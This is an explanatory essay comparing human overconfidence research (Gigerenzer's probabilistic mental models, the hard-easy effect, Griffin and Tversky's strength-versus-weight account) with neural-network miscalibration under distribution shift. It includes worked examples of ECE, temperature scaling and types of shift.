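# Do theories of human miscalibration explain model overconfidence under distribution shift?

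## Confidence, calibration and distribution shift

Overconfidence is confidence that exceeds accuracy. In psychological studies, according to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people are typically right about 60% of the time when they rate an answer 70% likely to be right, about 75% of the time when they rate it 90% likely, and about 80% of the time when they say they are certain.

Like people, neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples to label images or produce text, are often overconfident. Their overconfidence tends to get worse under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a network learned from and the data it is later given. Psychologists have several rival explanations for human overconfidence, and whether any of them also applies to neural networks is an open question. Answering it requires measures that work for both people and networks.

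### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Confidence is the probability that a person or model assigns to its own answer being correct. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the right answer and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of a hundred answers at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right.

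Two numbers summarise how far a set of answers departs from this. The overconfidence score is mean confidence minus the proportion correct, which is the statistic that Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, describes as the usual one in psychology. A negative score means underconfidence. Machine-learning papers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

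$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Suppose three people, A, B and C, each answer twenty multiple-choice questions. Each reports 60% confidence in ten answers and 80% in the other ten.

| Person | Right, of ten answers at 60% | Right, of ten answers at 80% | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
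| A | 4 | 6 | 70% | 50% | +20 points | 20 points |
| B | 8 | 10 | 70% | 90% | −20 points | 20 points |
| C | 8 | 6 | 70% | 70% | 0 | 20 points |

Person A answers 10 of 20 questions correctly with a mean confidence of 70%, so their overconfidence score is +20. Their answers are split evenly between the 60% bin, where 40% are correct, and the 80% bin, where 60% are correct. The gap is 20 points in each bin, so the ECE is also 20. Person B is underconfident by the same amount. Person C is underconfident in one bin and overconfident in the other. All three have the same ECE because the formula averages the sizes of the gaps and ignores their signs. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the overconfidence score alongside ECE for this reason.

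The overconfidence score has the opposite weakness. It can be zero because errors cancel, as they do for person C. Keeping the signs in the ECE formula gives the overconfidence score again, though its sign depends on the order of subtraction. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the signed version can never exceed ECE in absolute value, and that a smaller absolute value indicates a mixture of over- and underconfidence. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) therefore recommends reading the two together. *V-ECE* (2026) instead splits the calibration error into overconfident and underconfident parts that add up to the total. For person C, each part would be 10 points.

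This kind of cancellation happens in practice. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, a text model that picks one answer from a list its user supplies, on 1,065 questions. On questions with twelve options, its mean confidence was 95% and its accuracy 72%. On those with three to five options, the figures were 63% and 69%. ECE was 7.3 points when they pooled all the questions, but averaged 14.3 when they computed it separately for each type of question. In their simulations, even a perfectly calibrated model could reach an ECE of about 20 points by chance in a group of 25 questions, so small samples need some caution.

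### Overestimation, overplacement and overprecision

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three different things, which Moore and Healy (2008) separate with quiz examples in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is rating your own performance too high, as when a student thinks she got five of ten questions right but got three. Overplacement is rating yourself too high relative to others, as when she believes her score was the best in the class but half the class did better. Overprecision is being too certain of any belief. If a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, and 20 of them scored above five, the group is overprecise even though its members expected low scores.

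The standard experiment measures confidence one question at a time, so it cannot separate overestimation from overprecision. In Moore and Healy's example, a person is asked whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. If she is too sure of "liqueur", she both overestimates her chance of being right and places too much certainty in a belief about absinthe. Separating the two requires a question about a whole test, such as "How many did you get right, and how sure are you of that number?" Michael and colleagues, whose team includes Moore, point out that the same limit applies to language models. An overconfidence score built from single answers, whether from people or models, therefore measures overestimation and overprecision together. It does not measure overplacement, which requires comparing the answerer with others.

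### How a model yields a confidence

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, for example a photograph to "cat", "dog" or "fox". Its last layer produces one number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the answer, and that probability is the confidence:

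$$\hat{p} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

With logits of 3, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the model answers "cat" with a confidence of 84%.

There are several ways to measure a language model's confidence. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so on a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it chooses can serve as its confidence. The model can also be asked to write down a number, which is called its stated confidence. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model sees the question and its own full answer, then writes a number from 0 to 100. The same paper uses a hybrid called P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true or false and takes the probability of the token for "True". Other methods ask the same question several times and measure how well the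 answers agree. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, 13 of them based on such agreement.

A model's stated confidence can differ from its token probabilities. Michael and colleagues compared the two for GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1, and found that token probabilities tended to be higher, while stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. They acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The models reasoned in writing before they answered, and once the text contains "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" becomes very probable for reasons that have little to do with whether C is right. When two experiments on language models disagree about overconfidence, a useful first check is whether they measured the same kind of confidence.

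### Temperature scaling

Engineers can adjust a trained model's confidences without retraining it, a step known as recalibration. The commonest method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. One sets aside labelled examples that the network did not train on, leaves the network itself alone, and divides all its logits by a single positive number $T$, the temperature:

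$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

One then picks the $T$ with the lowest average penalty on the held-out examples, where the penalty for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A confident mistake therefore gets a large penalty. The same $T$ then applies to every later input. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. With $T = 2$, the logits 3, 1 and 0 become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and confidence in "cat" falls from 84% to 63%. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so the answer is still "cat" and accuracy stays the same.

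Temperature scaling is simple but works very well on familiar data. Guo and colleagues used it to cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one 110-layer image network. But they assume that the training, held-out and test examples all come from the same distribution, and a single temperature can only raise all confidences or lower them all. Laya needed opposite corrections for its two large groups of questions, and when Khan and Misri fitted one temperature to everything, the pooled ECE rose from 7.3 to 17.3 points. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, observes that the method also assumes each input has exactly one right label, which fails where human annotators really disagree.

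### Kinds of distribution shift

The joint distribution of the input $X$ and the correct answer $Y$ factors in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts into three kinds, according to which of these factors changes and which stays fixed.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and answer, $P(Y \mid X)$, does not. An example is a classifier trained on sharp photographs that now receives blurred ones, provided that blurring doesn't change the correct label. Calibration can still fail, because it compares confidence with average accuracy over all the inputs that get the same confidence. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to sharp and blurred pictures alike, and is right on 95% of the sharp ones and 65% of the blurred ones. It is perfectly calibrated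 on an equal mixture of the two, but overconfident by 15 points on blurred pictures alone. Only a model whose confidence matched its true chance of being right on each input would be safe from this.

*Concept shift*, or concept drift, is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. A model that predicts students' exam results from their homework marks would face concept shift if the examiners adopted a stricter standard. The homework marks would look the same as before, so the model's confidences would not change, and any change in its overconfidence would come entirely from its accuracy.

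*Label shift* is a change in how common each answer is, while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of a disease that becomes rarer through prevention while infected people go on behaving as before. Suppose 90% of infected people and 10% of healthy people have a certain symptom, and a model was trained when half the population was infected. It will correctly give 90% confidence to "infected" for patients with the symptom and to "healthy" for patients without it. If only 10% of people are later infected, a thousand patients will include 90 infected and 90 healthy people with the symptom, so the model will be right about only half of this group. Of the 820 patients without the symptom, 810 will be healthy, so its 90% confidence will be too low. Overall, it will get 900 of the thousand right, so its accuracy will equal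 its average confidence. ECE will also be zero because both groups fall into the same confidence bin, so neither measure will detect that the model has become badly overconfident about patients with the symptom.

Real shifts usually mix the three kinds, and it can be hard to tell from a test set alone which one is at work.

### How a shift changes overconfidence

Since the overconfidence score is mean confidence minus accuracy, the change in the score between two sets of data is

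$$\Delta\,\text{overconfidence} = \Delta\,\text{mean confidence} - \Delta\,\text{accuracy}.$$

Suppose a model has 90% confidence and 90% accuracy on familiar data, but 80% confidence and 60% accuracy on new data. Its confidence falls by 10 points and its accuracy by 30, so its overconfidence rises from 0 to 20 points. Confidence falls by only a third of the amount needed to match accuracy. We therefore can't tell whether a model is overconfident on unfamiliar inputs just from a report that it "becomes less confident" on them.

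The model's initial calibration also matters. A model that starts with 70% confidence and 90% accuracy is underconfident by 20 points. If a shift takes both figures to 65%, the gap between them falls to zero, although the model has become much worse at its task. ECE doesn't follow such a simple rule. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a form of calibration training. After this training, one measure of language-model confidence had an ECE of 9.67 points on tasks like those in the training and 18.19 on other tasks. Calibration was clearly worse on the other tasks, but without the mean confidence and the accuracy, we can't tell whether the model was overconfident or underconfident there, or which of the two figures changed.

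The identity is only arithmetic, so it holds whatever the cause. An explanation of overconfidence has to account for why confidence changes less than accuracy does.

### The hard-easy effect and its three explanations

People show a very similar pattern, called the hard-easy effect. They are overconfident on hard sets of questions, and less overconfident or even underconfident on easy ones. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) put the crossover at about 75% correct for general-knowledge questions with two options. Accuracy drops more than confidence does from the easy set to the hard set. A test that is harder than the training data is one form of distribution shift, so the dispute over human overconfidence may bear on models too.

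There are three competing explanations of human miscalibration. According to the item-selection account in *Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991), people's confidence fits the world they know, but tests contain too many questions on which normally reliable clues point to the wrong answer. The error account, which Juslin and colleagues trace to Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), attributes miscalibration to random error in confidence reports or in the measurement of accuracy, without any bias in the underlying judgment. Only the insufficient-adjustment account, from Griffin and Tversky's *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), attributes a systematic bias to people. On this account, they attend too much to how striking the evidence is and too little to its statistical reliability, as Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues summarise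 the latter point in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (2001).

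## The German cities experiments and probabilistic mental model theory

The item-selection account rests on Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory of probabilistic mental models (PMM theory), which describes how people form confidence in their answers. The theory covers spontaneous answers to two-option questions, such as whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants.

### From a question to a confidence

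According to this theory, people first try to answer from memory. Someone who recalls that Heidelberg has between 100,000 and 200,000 inhabitants and Bonn more than 290,000 can say with 100% confidence that Bonn is larger. People can also use simple logic at this step. Someone who sees the letter P on a car and remembers that Polish cars carry PL can conclude that the car comes from Portugal. Because memory sometimes fails, some of these certain answers will be wrong, so the theory allows for some overconfidence among them. But most questions need more than memory. In a 1987 study cited by Gigerenzer and colleagues, Allwood and Montgomery estimated from people's spoken reasoning that direct recognition settled only about 19% of general-knowledge questions.

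When the person cannot answer from memory, she builds a probabilistic mental model. She places the two cities in a reference class, a set of similar objects that she knows from experience, such as all the cities in Germany. Then she looks for cues, which are facts that tend to accompany a large population. One cue is whether a city has a team in the Bundesliga, the top German soccer league. Others are whether it is a state capital, whether its licence plates carry a short code (large cities usually have a single letter), and whether she has heard of it.

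A cue's ecological validity is how often it points to the right answer. For the Bundesliga cue, this is the share of city pairs in which the city with a team is larger, counting only pairs where one city has a team and the other doesn't. Gigerenzer and colleagues calculated a share of .91 for West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants in 1988/89. The cue validity is what a person believes this share to be.

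She tries the cues in order, starting with the one she believes to be most valid. A cue is usable only if she knows that one city has the feature and the other lacks it. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a Bundesliga team, so the soccer cue is no help and she has to move down her list, perhaps until she reaches the fact that Bonn was then the West German capital. The first usable cue ends the search. It fixes her answer, and its validity is her confidence:

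$$\text{confidence that } a \text{ is larger} = P(a \text{ larger than } b \mid a \text{ has the feature, } b \text{ does not};\ R),$$

where $R$ is the reference class. If she finds no usable cue, she guesses and reports 50%. She never combines cues, and she does not choose an answer first and assess it afterwards.

To connect the theory to calibration, Gigerenzer and colleagues also assume that people with repeated experience of a reference class hold cue validities close to the ecological ones, at least on average across a group. They call this a bold assumption and support it with research suggesting that people register how often things happen almost automatically. If it holds, a person who relies on the soccer cue will be 91% confident and, on randomly drawn pairs, right about 91% of the time. The argument is less exact for cues further down the list, because she uses them only on pairs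 that the better cues leave undecided, where they may be more or less reliable than in the reference class as a whole.

### What the theory predicts

Gigerenzer and colleagues explain the effect of question selection with two wine tasters, K and O. K offers O a bottle from his cellar if O can guess where the grapes grew. O knows the relevant cues and can usually name a region with some confidence. But K sometimes picks an atypical bottle to test him, so O is right less often than his confidence in each guess implies.

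Quiz writers behave much like K. In a geography test, they may well ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, because almost everyone wrongly picks New York, but they are unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. Gigerenzer and colleagues found no earlier study of confidence in general knowledge that had defined a reference class and drawn its questions at random.

Suppose that people answer every question on a test using a single cue, and that they know exactly how valid the cue is in the reference class.

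| Test | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, cue with validity .91 | 91% | 91% | 0 |
| Pairs chosen so that the same cue misleads in 30 of 100 | 91% | 70% | +21 points |
| Random pairs, weaker cue with validity .60 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Choosing misleading pairs lowers accuracy but not confidence, because people still judge the cue by how often it is right in the reference class. Leaving out misleading pairs altogether would make people underconfident.

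Difficulty alone does not produce overconfidence. Accuracy is 31 points lower on the random test with the weak cue than on the random test with the strong cue, but confidence is also 31 points lower, so the hard-easy effect vanishes. The effect can even reverse. The random test with the weak cue is harder than the misleading test (60% against 70% correct), yet only the misleading test produces overconfidence.

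The theory also covers questions about frequency, such as "How many of the last 50 did you get right?" People answer these from their experience of similar tests, so the reference class is sets of quiz questions rather than cities. An ordinary quiz is typical of that class, and people's estimates should be about right even when they are overconfident about single answers. A random sample of city pairs is easier than the quizzes they are used to, so they should underestimate their score on it. Gigerenzer and colleagues call the gap between people's confidence in single answers and their estimates of how many they got right the confidence-frequency effect.

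### Two experiments with random pairs of cities

To test these predictions, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and paired each with every other, which gave a representative set of 300 questions. The selected set was 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered all 350 questions and marked their confidence in each answer on a scale from 50% to 100%. After every 50 questions, they also estimated how many they had got right.

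The second experiment used 97 new students, a new draw of 21 cities (210 pairs) and the same general-knowledge questions. This time the researchers told participants explicitly that the percentage of correct answers at each confidence level should match that level.

| | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, general knowledge (selected) | 66.7% | 52.9% | +13.8 points |
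| Experiment 1, city pairs (representative) | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| Experiment 2, general knowledge (selected) | 71.6% | 56.2% | +15.4 points |
| Experiment 2, city pairs (representative) | 78.1% | 75.3% | +2.8 points |

In the first experiment, accuracy was almost 19 points lower on the general-knowledge questions than on the city questions, but confidence was only 4 points lower. When students said they were certain, they were correct about 91% of the time on the city questions and 72% of the time on general knowledge. This is roughly what the theory predicts if quiz writers choose questions on which good cues fail.

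PMM theory fits the city data less closely than it would appear from the score of −0.9. Students were underconfident when they reported low confidence and overconfident when they reported high confidence, and the two errors cancelled out, as they did for person C in the earlier example. PMM theory predicts good calibration at each level of confidence, except perhaps for answers that students are certain of because they remember them. Random error in the ratings would produce the pattern seen here, so the error account fits the city data too.

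Overconfidence also did not vanish completely in the second experiment. About half of the students could use the whole scale from 0% to 100%, and they were overconfident by 3.7 points on the cities, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Across the whole group of 97 students, 60 were overconfident on the cities and 37 were underconfident. On the general-knowledge questions, 92 were overconfident.

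The two sets also differed in subject matter. To check whether this explained the result, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of the first experiment's 300 city pairs that were as difficult as the 50 general-knowledge questions. Students were as overconfident on these pairs as on general knowledge, so the subject matter was not the reason. But the check does not show that selection was the cause, because the researchers chose the pairs by how often students had got them wrong. The subset was therefore both selected and hard, and either property could explain the overconfidence.

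Gigerenzer and colleagues also tried two remedies that had failed in earlier work. In the first experiment, they warned half of the students about overconfidence and offered half 20 marks or a bottle of champagne for the best performance. The warning made no difference. The prize raised confidence by an average of 3.6 points, mainly among students who had not been warned, but did not improve accuracy. They concede that their theory cannot explain this effect, although it was small compared with the effect of the choice of questions.

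### Knowing how many answers are wrong

The students' estimates of their total scores came out as predicted. In the first experiment, they underestimated their scores on the general-knowledge questions by about 1 question in 50, although they were overconfident by 14 points about single answers. On the city questions they underestimated their scores by about 9 in 50, and 71 of the 80 students guessed too low. One student guessed between 23 and 30 for each of the six blocks of city questions, but got between 32 and 40 right each time. In the second experiment, students who estimated their scores after every 50 questions put them at 52% on general knowledge and 63.5% on cities. The group's actual accuracy was 56% and 75%.

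Students seemed aware of the discrepancy. In the second experiment, 67 of the 97 estimated that fewer than 100% of their "100% confident" answers were right, although the instructions had told them that the two numbers should agree. Most of them explained in interviews that they had been sure of each answer, but knew that some would be wrong and could not tell which.

The gap between people's confidence in single answers and their estimates of how many they got right shrinks when they count over fewer questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues had some students estimate their score after every 10, 5 or 2 questions instead of every 50. Between series of 50 and series of 2, the gap fell from 18.9 to 6.9 points on general knowledge and from 15.7 to 3.3 on cities. If the gap arose simply because people use numbers differently when they rate an answer and when they count successes, it should have stayed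 the same. The results fit the idea that people who can still remember their confidence in the last two answers use it as a cue to their score.

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, point out that May had reported this effect in 1987. Students in her study got 72% of questions about psychology right, with a mean confidence of 81%, but estimated that they had got 63% right. Kahneman and Tversky explain such gaps by the difference between judging a case by its own details (the inside view) and treating it as one of many similar cases (the outside view). For example, students and professors know that academic projects tend to overrun, but still expect to finish their present one on time. Both this explanation and PMM theory predict that people will judge single answers and total scores differently, so the finding doesn't favor either one.

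### Are judgments of frequency free of overconfidence?

Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, drew a stronger conclusion from the same experiments. Many statisticians hold that probability is about long-run frequencies and that a single event has no probability. On that view, experimenters are confused when they compare confidence in single answers with the proportion correct. Gigerenzer argued that the overconfidence disappears when one compares estimated frequencies with true frequencies.

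Kahneman and Tversky reject the philosophical part of this argument, because most experimenters tell participants to match their confidence to their expected accuracy. They give the example of a surgeon who is 99% confident that a patient will recover completely. If only 75% of the surgeon's predictions made with that confidence are correct, the patient has reason to be upset, whatever statisticians mean by probability.

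Brenner, Koehler and colleagues tested the empirical part in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996). They had 206 Stanford students rate their own personalities on three scales, such as extrovert versus introvert, and then answer 78 two-option questions about their habits and the jobs that would suit them. Another 39 students saw only a personality profile, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive". Some predicted how one randomly chosen person with that profile had answered each question and gave their confidence. The others predicted what most people with the profile had answered and estimated the size of that majority.

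The two groups gave nearly the same numbers. Across both, mean confidence was 72.1% and accuracy 59.6%, so asking about frequencies did not remove the overconfidence. For the two profiles, the predictions correlated .96 and .89 with a separate group's judgments of what was typical of each profile. Students would have done better if they had ignored the profile and gone by how common each answer was among their peers in general.

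This is good evidence against the claim that overconfidence disappears whenever people judge frequencies, but weaker evidence against PMM theory. In the German experiments, the question about the total score introduced a new reference class, earlier tests. In the Stanford experiment, both groups were judging the same class, people with a given profile, so PMM theory gives no reason to expect different answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues had written that frequency judgments can be miscalibrated for the same reasons as confidence. The overconfidence is also compatible with their theory, because Brenner and colleagues chose the questions to cover a wide range of activities and attitudes rather than drawing them at random.

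Other errors in frequency judgments are harder to reconcile with an accurate memory for how often things occur. Kahneman and Tversky recall an experiment in which people estimated how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" would appear in four pages of text, and how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The median estimate for "-ing" words was nearly three times as high because they are easier to think of. The true number cannot be higher, since every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

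### Random samples that are hard

In both German experiments, the random sets were also the easier ones, so a hard-easy effect could have produced the same result. Evidence for the theory therefore has to come from random sets that differ in difficulty.

Gigerenzer and colleagues found support for their theory in older studies. In an experiment by Keren, people identified letters after a short or a long exposure. Their accuracy was 63.5% in one condition and 77.2% in the other, but overconfidence did not differ significantly from zero in either. Ronis and Yates had people predict basketball games and answer general-knowledge questions. The games were harder, but people were less overconfident about them. The theory predicts this reversal, since nobody can select future games for surprising results. However, Gigerenzer and colleagues applied their theory to these studies after the results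 were known, and it cannot explain why people were considerably underconfident on an easy visual task of Keren's.

In *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic...*, Hoffrage (2011) reports two experiments that tested the point directly. In the earlier one, 56 students, mostly from Konstanz, compared randomly drawn pairs of German cities and of American cities. Hoffrage expected the American pairs to be much harder, but students got 76.0% of them right, compared with 75.7% of the German pairs. Many students had never heard of some of the American cities, and a colleague suggested that they had assumed the unknown city was the smaller one, which is usually a good guess. Because the two sets were equally difficult, the experiment could not separate the effects of difficulty and sampling. Students were modestly overconfident on the German cities, by 3.8 points, and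 modestly underconfident on the American ones, by 3.7 points.

The later experiment worked as planned. A hundred students in Salzburg compared famous people drawn from a list. Judging which of two people had lived longer was hard (57.1% correct), and judging which was born earlier was easier (73.5%). Overconfidence was 5.2 points on the hard questions and 3.3 on the easy ones. From the easy questions to the hard ones, accuracy fell by 16.4 points and confidence fell nearly as much, by 14.5. This is the best evidence in these experiments that difficulty alone has little effect on overconfidence, although the theory predicts none on either set and both showed a little.

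Brenner and colleagues cite evidence that people can be overconfident even on randomly sampled questions. When Griffin and Tversky asked which of two randomly chosen American states had more people, mean confidence was 75% and accuracy was 68%, and overconfidence was greater on harder questions about the states. Brenner and colleagues also cite a summary of about 25 data sets, all from random samples. People were overconfident in all five sets where they got at most 65% right, by 7 points on average, and underconfident in all four where they got more than 78% right, by 5 points on average. Overconfidence also occurs in tasks for which nobody writes the questions, such as physicians' diagnoses of pneumonia and economists' forecasts of recession.

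The literal prediction of zero overconfidence on every random sample is therefore false. The weaker claim that selecting questions adds overconfidence beyond what their difficulty produces could still be true. The two experiments cannot establish this because their selected questions were also the hard ones, which is why Juslin and colleagues later compared 130 samples of questions.

### The choice of reference class

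Random sampling requires a defined population, and Kahneman and Tversky doubt that anyone can define one for questions about politics or baseball. Even for German cities, which seem easier because they can all be listed, the researcher has to choose a minimum size.

In a third experiment, Hoffrage found that this decision matters a great deal. Sixty Salzburg students compared American cities. Half saw pairs from the 75 largest cities (all with more than 200,000 inhabitants), and half saw pairs from the 32 largest (all with more than 400,000). The cleanest comparison is between the 20 students who received purely random pairs, 10 students for each list.

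| Random pairs from | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 75 largest cities | 70.7% | 72.3% | −1.6 points |
| The 32 largest cities | 73.6% | 61.5% | +12.1 points |

Each group had only ten students, but the other 40 students showed almost the same difference. For those 40, Hoffrage controlled how often they knew more about one city than about the other.

Accuracy was lower on the shorter list because cues work less well among large cities. Small cities are mostly unknown and lack features such as soccer teams, so a longer list contains more pairs in which recognition or a cue correctly indicates the larger city. Hoffrage calculated that the validity of one cue for German cities dropped from 77% to 0% as the minimum population changed. But confidence was higher on the shorter list. Hoffrage suggests that students recognised a larger share of its cities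 and took this as a sign that they would do well.

Both lists were clearly defined reference classes and both samples were random, so PMM theory predicts no overconfidence on either. A defender could reply that the students had a wider class in mind, perhaps all the American cities they had ever come across, of which the 32 largest are not representative. That may be right, but if researchers can choose the reference class after seeing the results, the theory will fit almost anything. Gigerenzer and colleagues had listed the choice of reference class among their open questions, and Hoffrage admits to having no good answer. Suggested solutions are to use small, complete classes, such as all African states, or to build artificial worlds in which the experimenter controls what people have seen.

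### When the environment changes

In PMM theory, overconfidence can come from people having the wrong cue validities as well as from the selection of questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues mention a change in the environment, including one made by an experimenter, as one way the validities can become wrong. A mental model that used to fit will then err in a predictable way. This is the closest the theory comes to addressing distribution shift.

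Suppose that several clubs from small towns are promoted to the Bundesliga, and the soccer cue's ecological validity falls from .91 to .70. The theory predicts that people who have not noticed will still be 91% confident when they use the cue, but will be right only 70% of the time. Their overconfidence of 21 points is as large as on the test with misleading pairs, and a test writer looking only at the scores could not tell the two cases apart. A new random sample of questions from the current environment would distinguish them. The overconfidence would disappear if the questions were at fault, but remain if people's beliefs about the cue were out of date. If the change had made the cue more reliable, people would be underconfident instead. The theory does not cover how quickly people notice such changes and revise their cue validities.

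Neither German experiment tested what happens when the environment changes. The students answered questions about cities in their own country, which the researchers chose because they expected students to know them well. The low overconfidence on random pairs supports the assumption that people's beliefs about cues fit a familiar environment on average.

There is also some evidence that people learn cue validities badly even when nothing changes. Kahneman and Tversky describe an experiment by Gluck and Bower in which people diagnosed 250 imaginary patients from four symptoms. A quarter of the patients had a rare disease and the rest a common one, and participants learned after each guess whether they were right. They then estimated how often patients with each symptom had the rare disease, but ignored how common each disease was. Someone who judges this way would estimate that half of the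 patients with a symptom equally typical of both diseases have the rare one, when only a quarter do. Still, the participants had much less experience with these diseases than most people have with the cities in their own country.

### The search for cues

The theory's account of how people search for cues has the least evidence. The 1991 experiments recorded answers and confidences, but not which cue a student used on each question. In interviews, students mentioned cues, for instance that most cities in the Ruhr, Germany's industrial centre, are large. This shows that people use cues, but not that they try them in order of validity or stop at the first usable one. Gigerenzer and colleagues list the order of search as an open question, along with when combining several cues is better than relying on one. Good calibration on random pairs does not settle either question, because any method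 that gave people a correct idea of how often they are right would produce it.

They do offer one indirect test. Koriat and colleagues had proposed that people become overconfident because they look for evidence in favour of the answer they have already chosen. If so, writing down a reason against that answer should lower their confidence. PMM theory predicts no overall change, because a person who has to find a contrary cue goes further down her list of cues and may also find more that favour her answer. In Koriat and colleagues' experiment, writing down a contrary reason lowered overconfidence by 2 points, and writing down one reason on each side lowered it by 1. Neither change was statistically significant. This counts against the search for favourable evidence as the main cause of overconfidence, but it is little evidence about the order in which people try cues.

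Later critics questioned whether memory could supply that order of cues, since this seems to require an automatic count of how often each cue has been right. *Fast and frugal heuristics are plausible models of cognition* (2008) argues that people can also get the order from evolution or from one another, without counting. But calibration needs more than an order, because a person who knows only that one cue is better than another does not know whether to be 70% or 90% confident.

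In Hoffrage's experiment with American cities, students reported what they knew about each city. When they recognised both cities' names but knew nothing else about either, they should have had no usable cue and given 50% confidence. Their mean confidence was 66%, and they were right 56.5% of the time. When they had heard of neither city, they were also right 56.5% of the time, but their mean confidence was 56%. Familiar names seem to have made them more confident without making them more accurate, which the theory does not explain.

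The theory does better on pairs in which students recognised one city by name only and had never heard of the other. Recognition is then the only cue, so the theory predicts that confidence will equal the cue's validity. Students who saw the 75 largest cities had a mean confidence of 61% on these pairs, and later estimated that the recognised city is the larger one 61% of the time. For the 32 largest cities, the figures were 66% and 64%. Confidence matched what students believed about the cue, although they may have based the later estimates on their earlier ratings. These beliefs were wrong in both groups. The recognised city was larger in 70% of such pairs among the 75 cities and in 61% among the 32, yet students who saw the 32 cities gave the cue a slightly higher estimate.

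## The dispute over the hard-easy effect

In both German cities experiments, the random questions were also the easy ones, so difficulty alone might explain the results. Juslin and colleagues credit Lichtenstein and Fischhoff with drawing attention in 1977 to the hard-easy effect and its crossover at about 75% correct.

Griffin and Tversky used this finding against PMM theory in 1992. They argued that the difference in difficulty between the city and general-knowledge questions could account for all the extra overconfidence on general knowledge. In their own test with randomly paired American states, participants got 68% of the population questions right, but only 51% of those about voting rates and 49% of those about education levels. The participants were overconfident on all three topics, although nobody had picked the pairs to mislead them.

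### Strength and weight of evidence

In Griffin and Tversky's insufficient-adjustment account, people rely too much on the strength of evidence and too little on its weight. In a letter of recommendation, for example, strength is how warm the letter is, and weight is how credible the writer is. This account predicts that people will be overconfident when strong evidence has little weight and underconfident when weak evidence has a lot.

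They tested this with imaginary coins. Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, included an early draft of their paper that describes the experiments. In one of them, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They then saw the results of some spins and judged how likely it was that the coin favoured heads. With $h$ heads and $t$ tails in $n$ spins, the correct answer follows from

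$$\log\frac{P(\text{coin favours heads})}{P(\text{coin favours tails})} = n \times \frac{h-t}{n} \times \log\frac{0.6}{0.4}.$$

The weight of the evidence is the number of spins, $n$, and its strength is the surplus of heads over tails as a share of the spins, $(h-t)/n$. Their product is $h-t$, so the correct confidence depends only on the surplus. Four of the samples had five more heads than tails, so the correct confidence was 88% for each.

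| Heads | Tails | Correct confidence | Students' median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 2 | 88% | 77% |
| 11 | 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

Students were slightly overconfident after five heads in a row and 28 points underconfident after 33 spins. Griffin and Tversky fitted an equation to the judgments and found that strength had nearly six times as much influence as weight, whereas the correct rule gives them equal influence.

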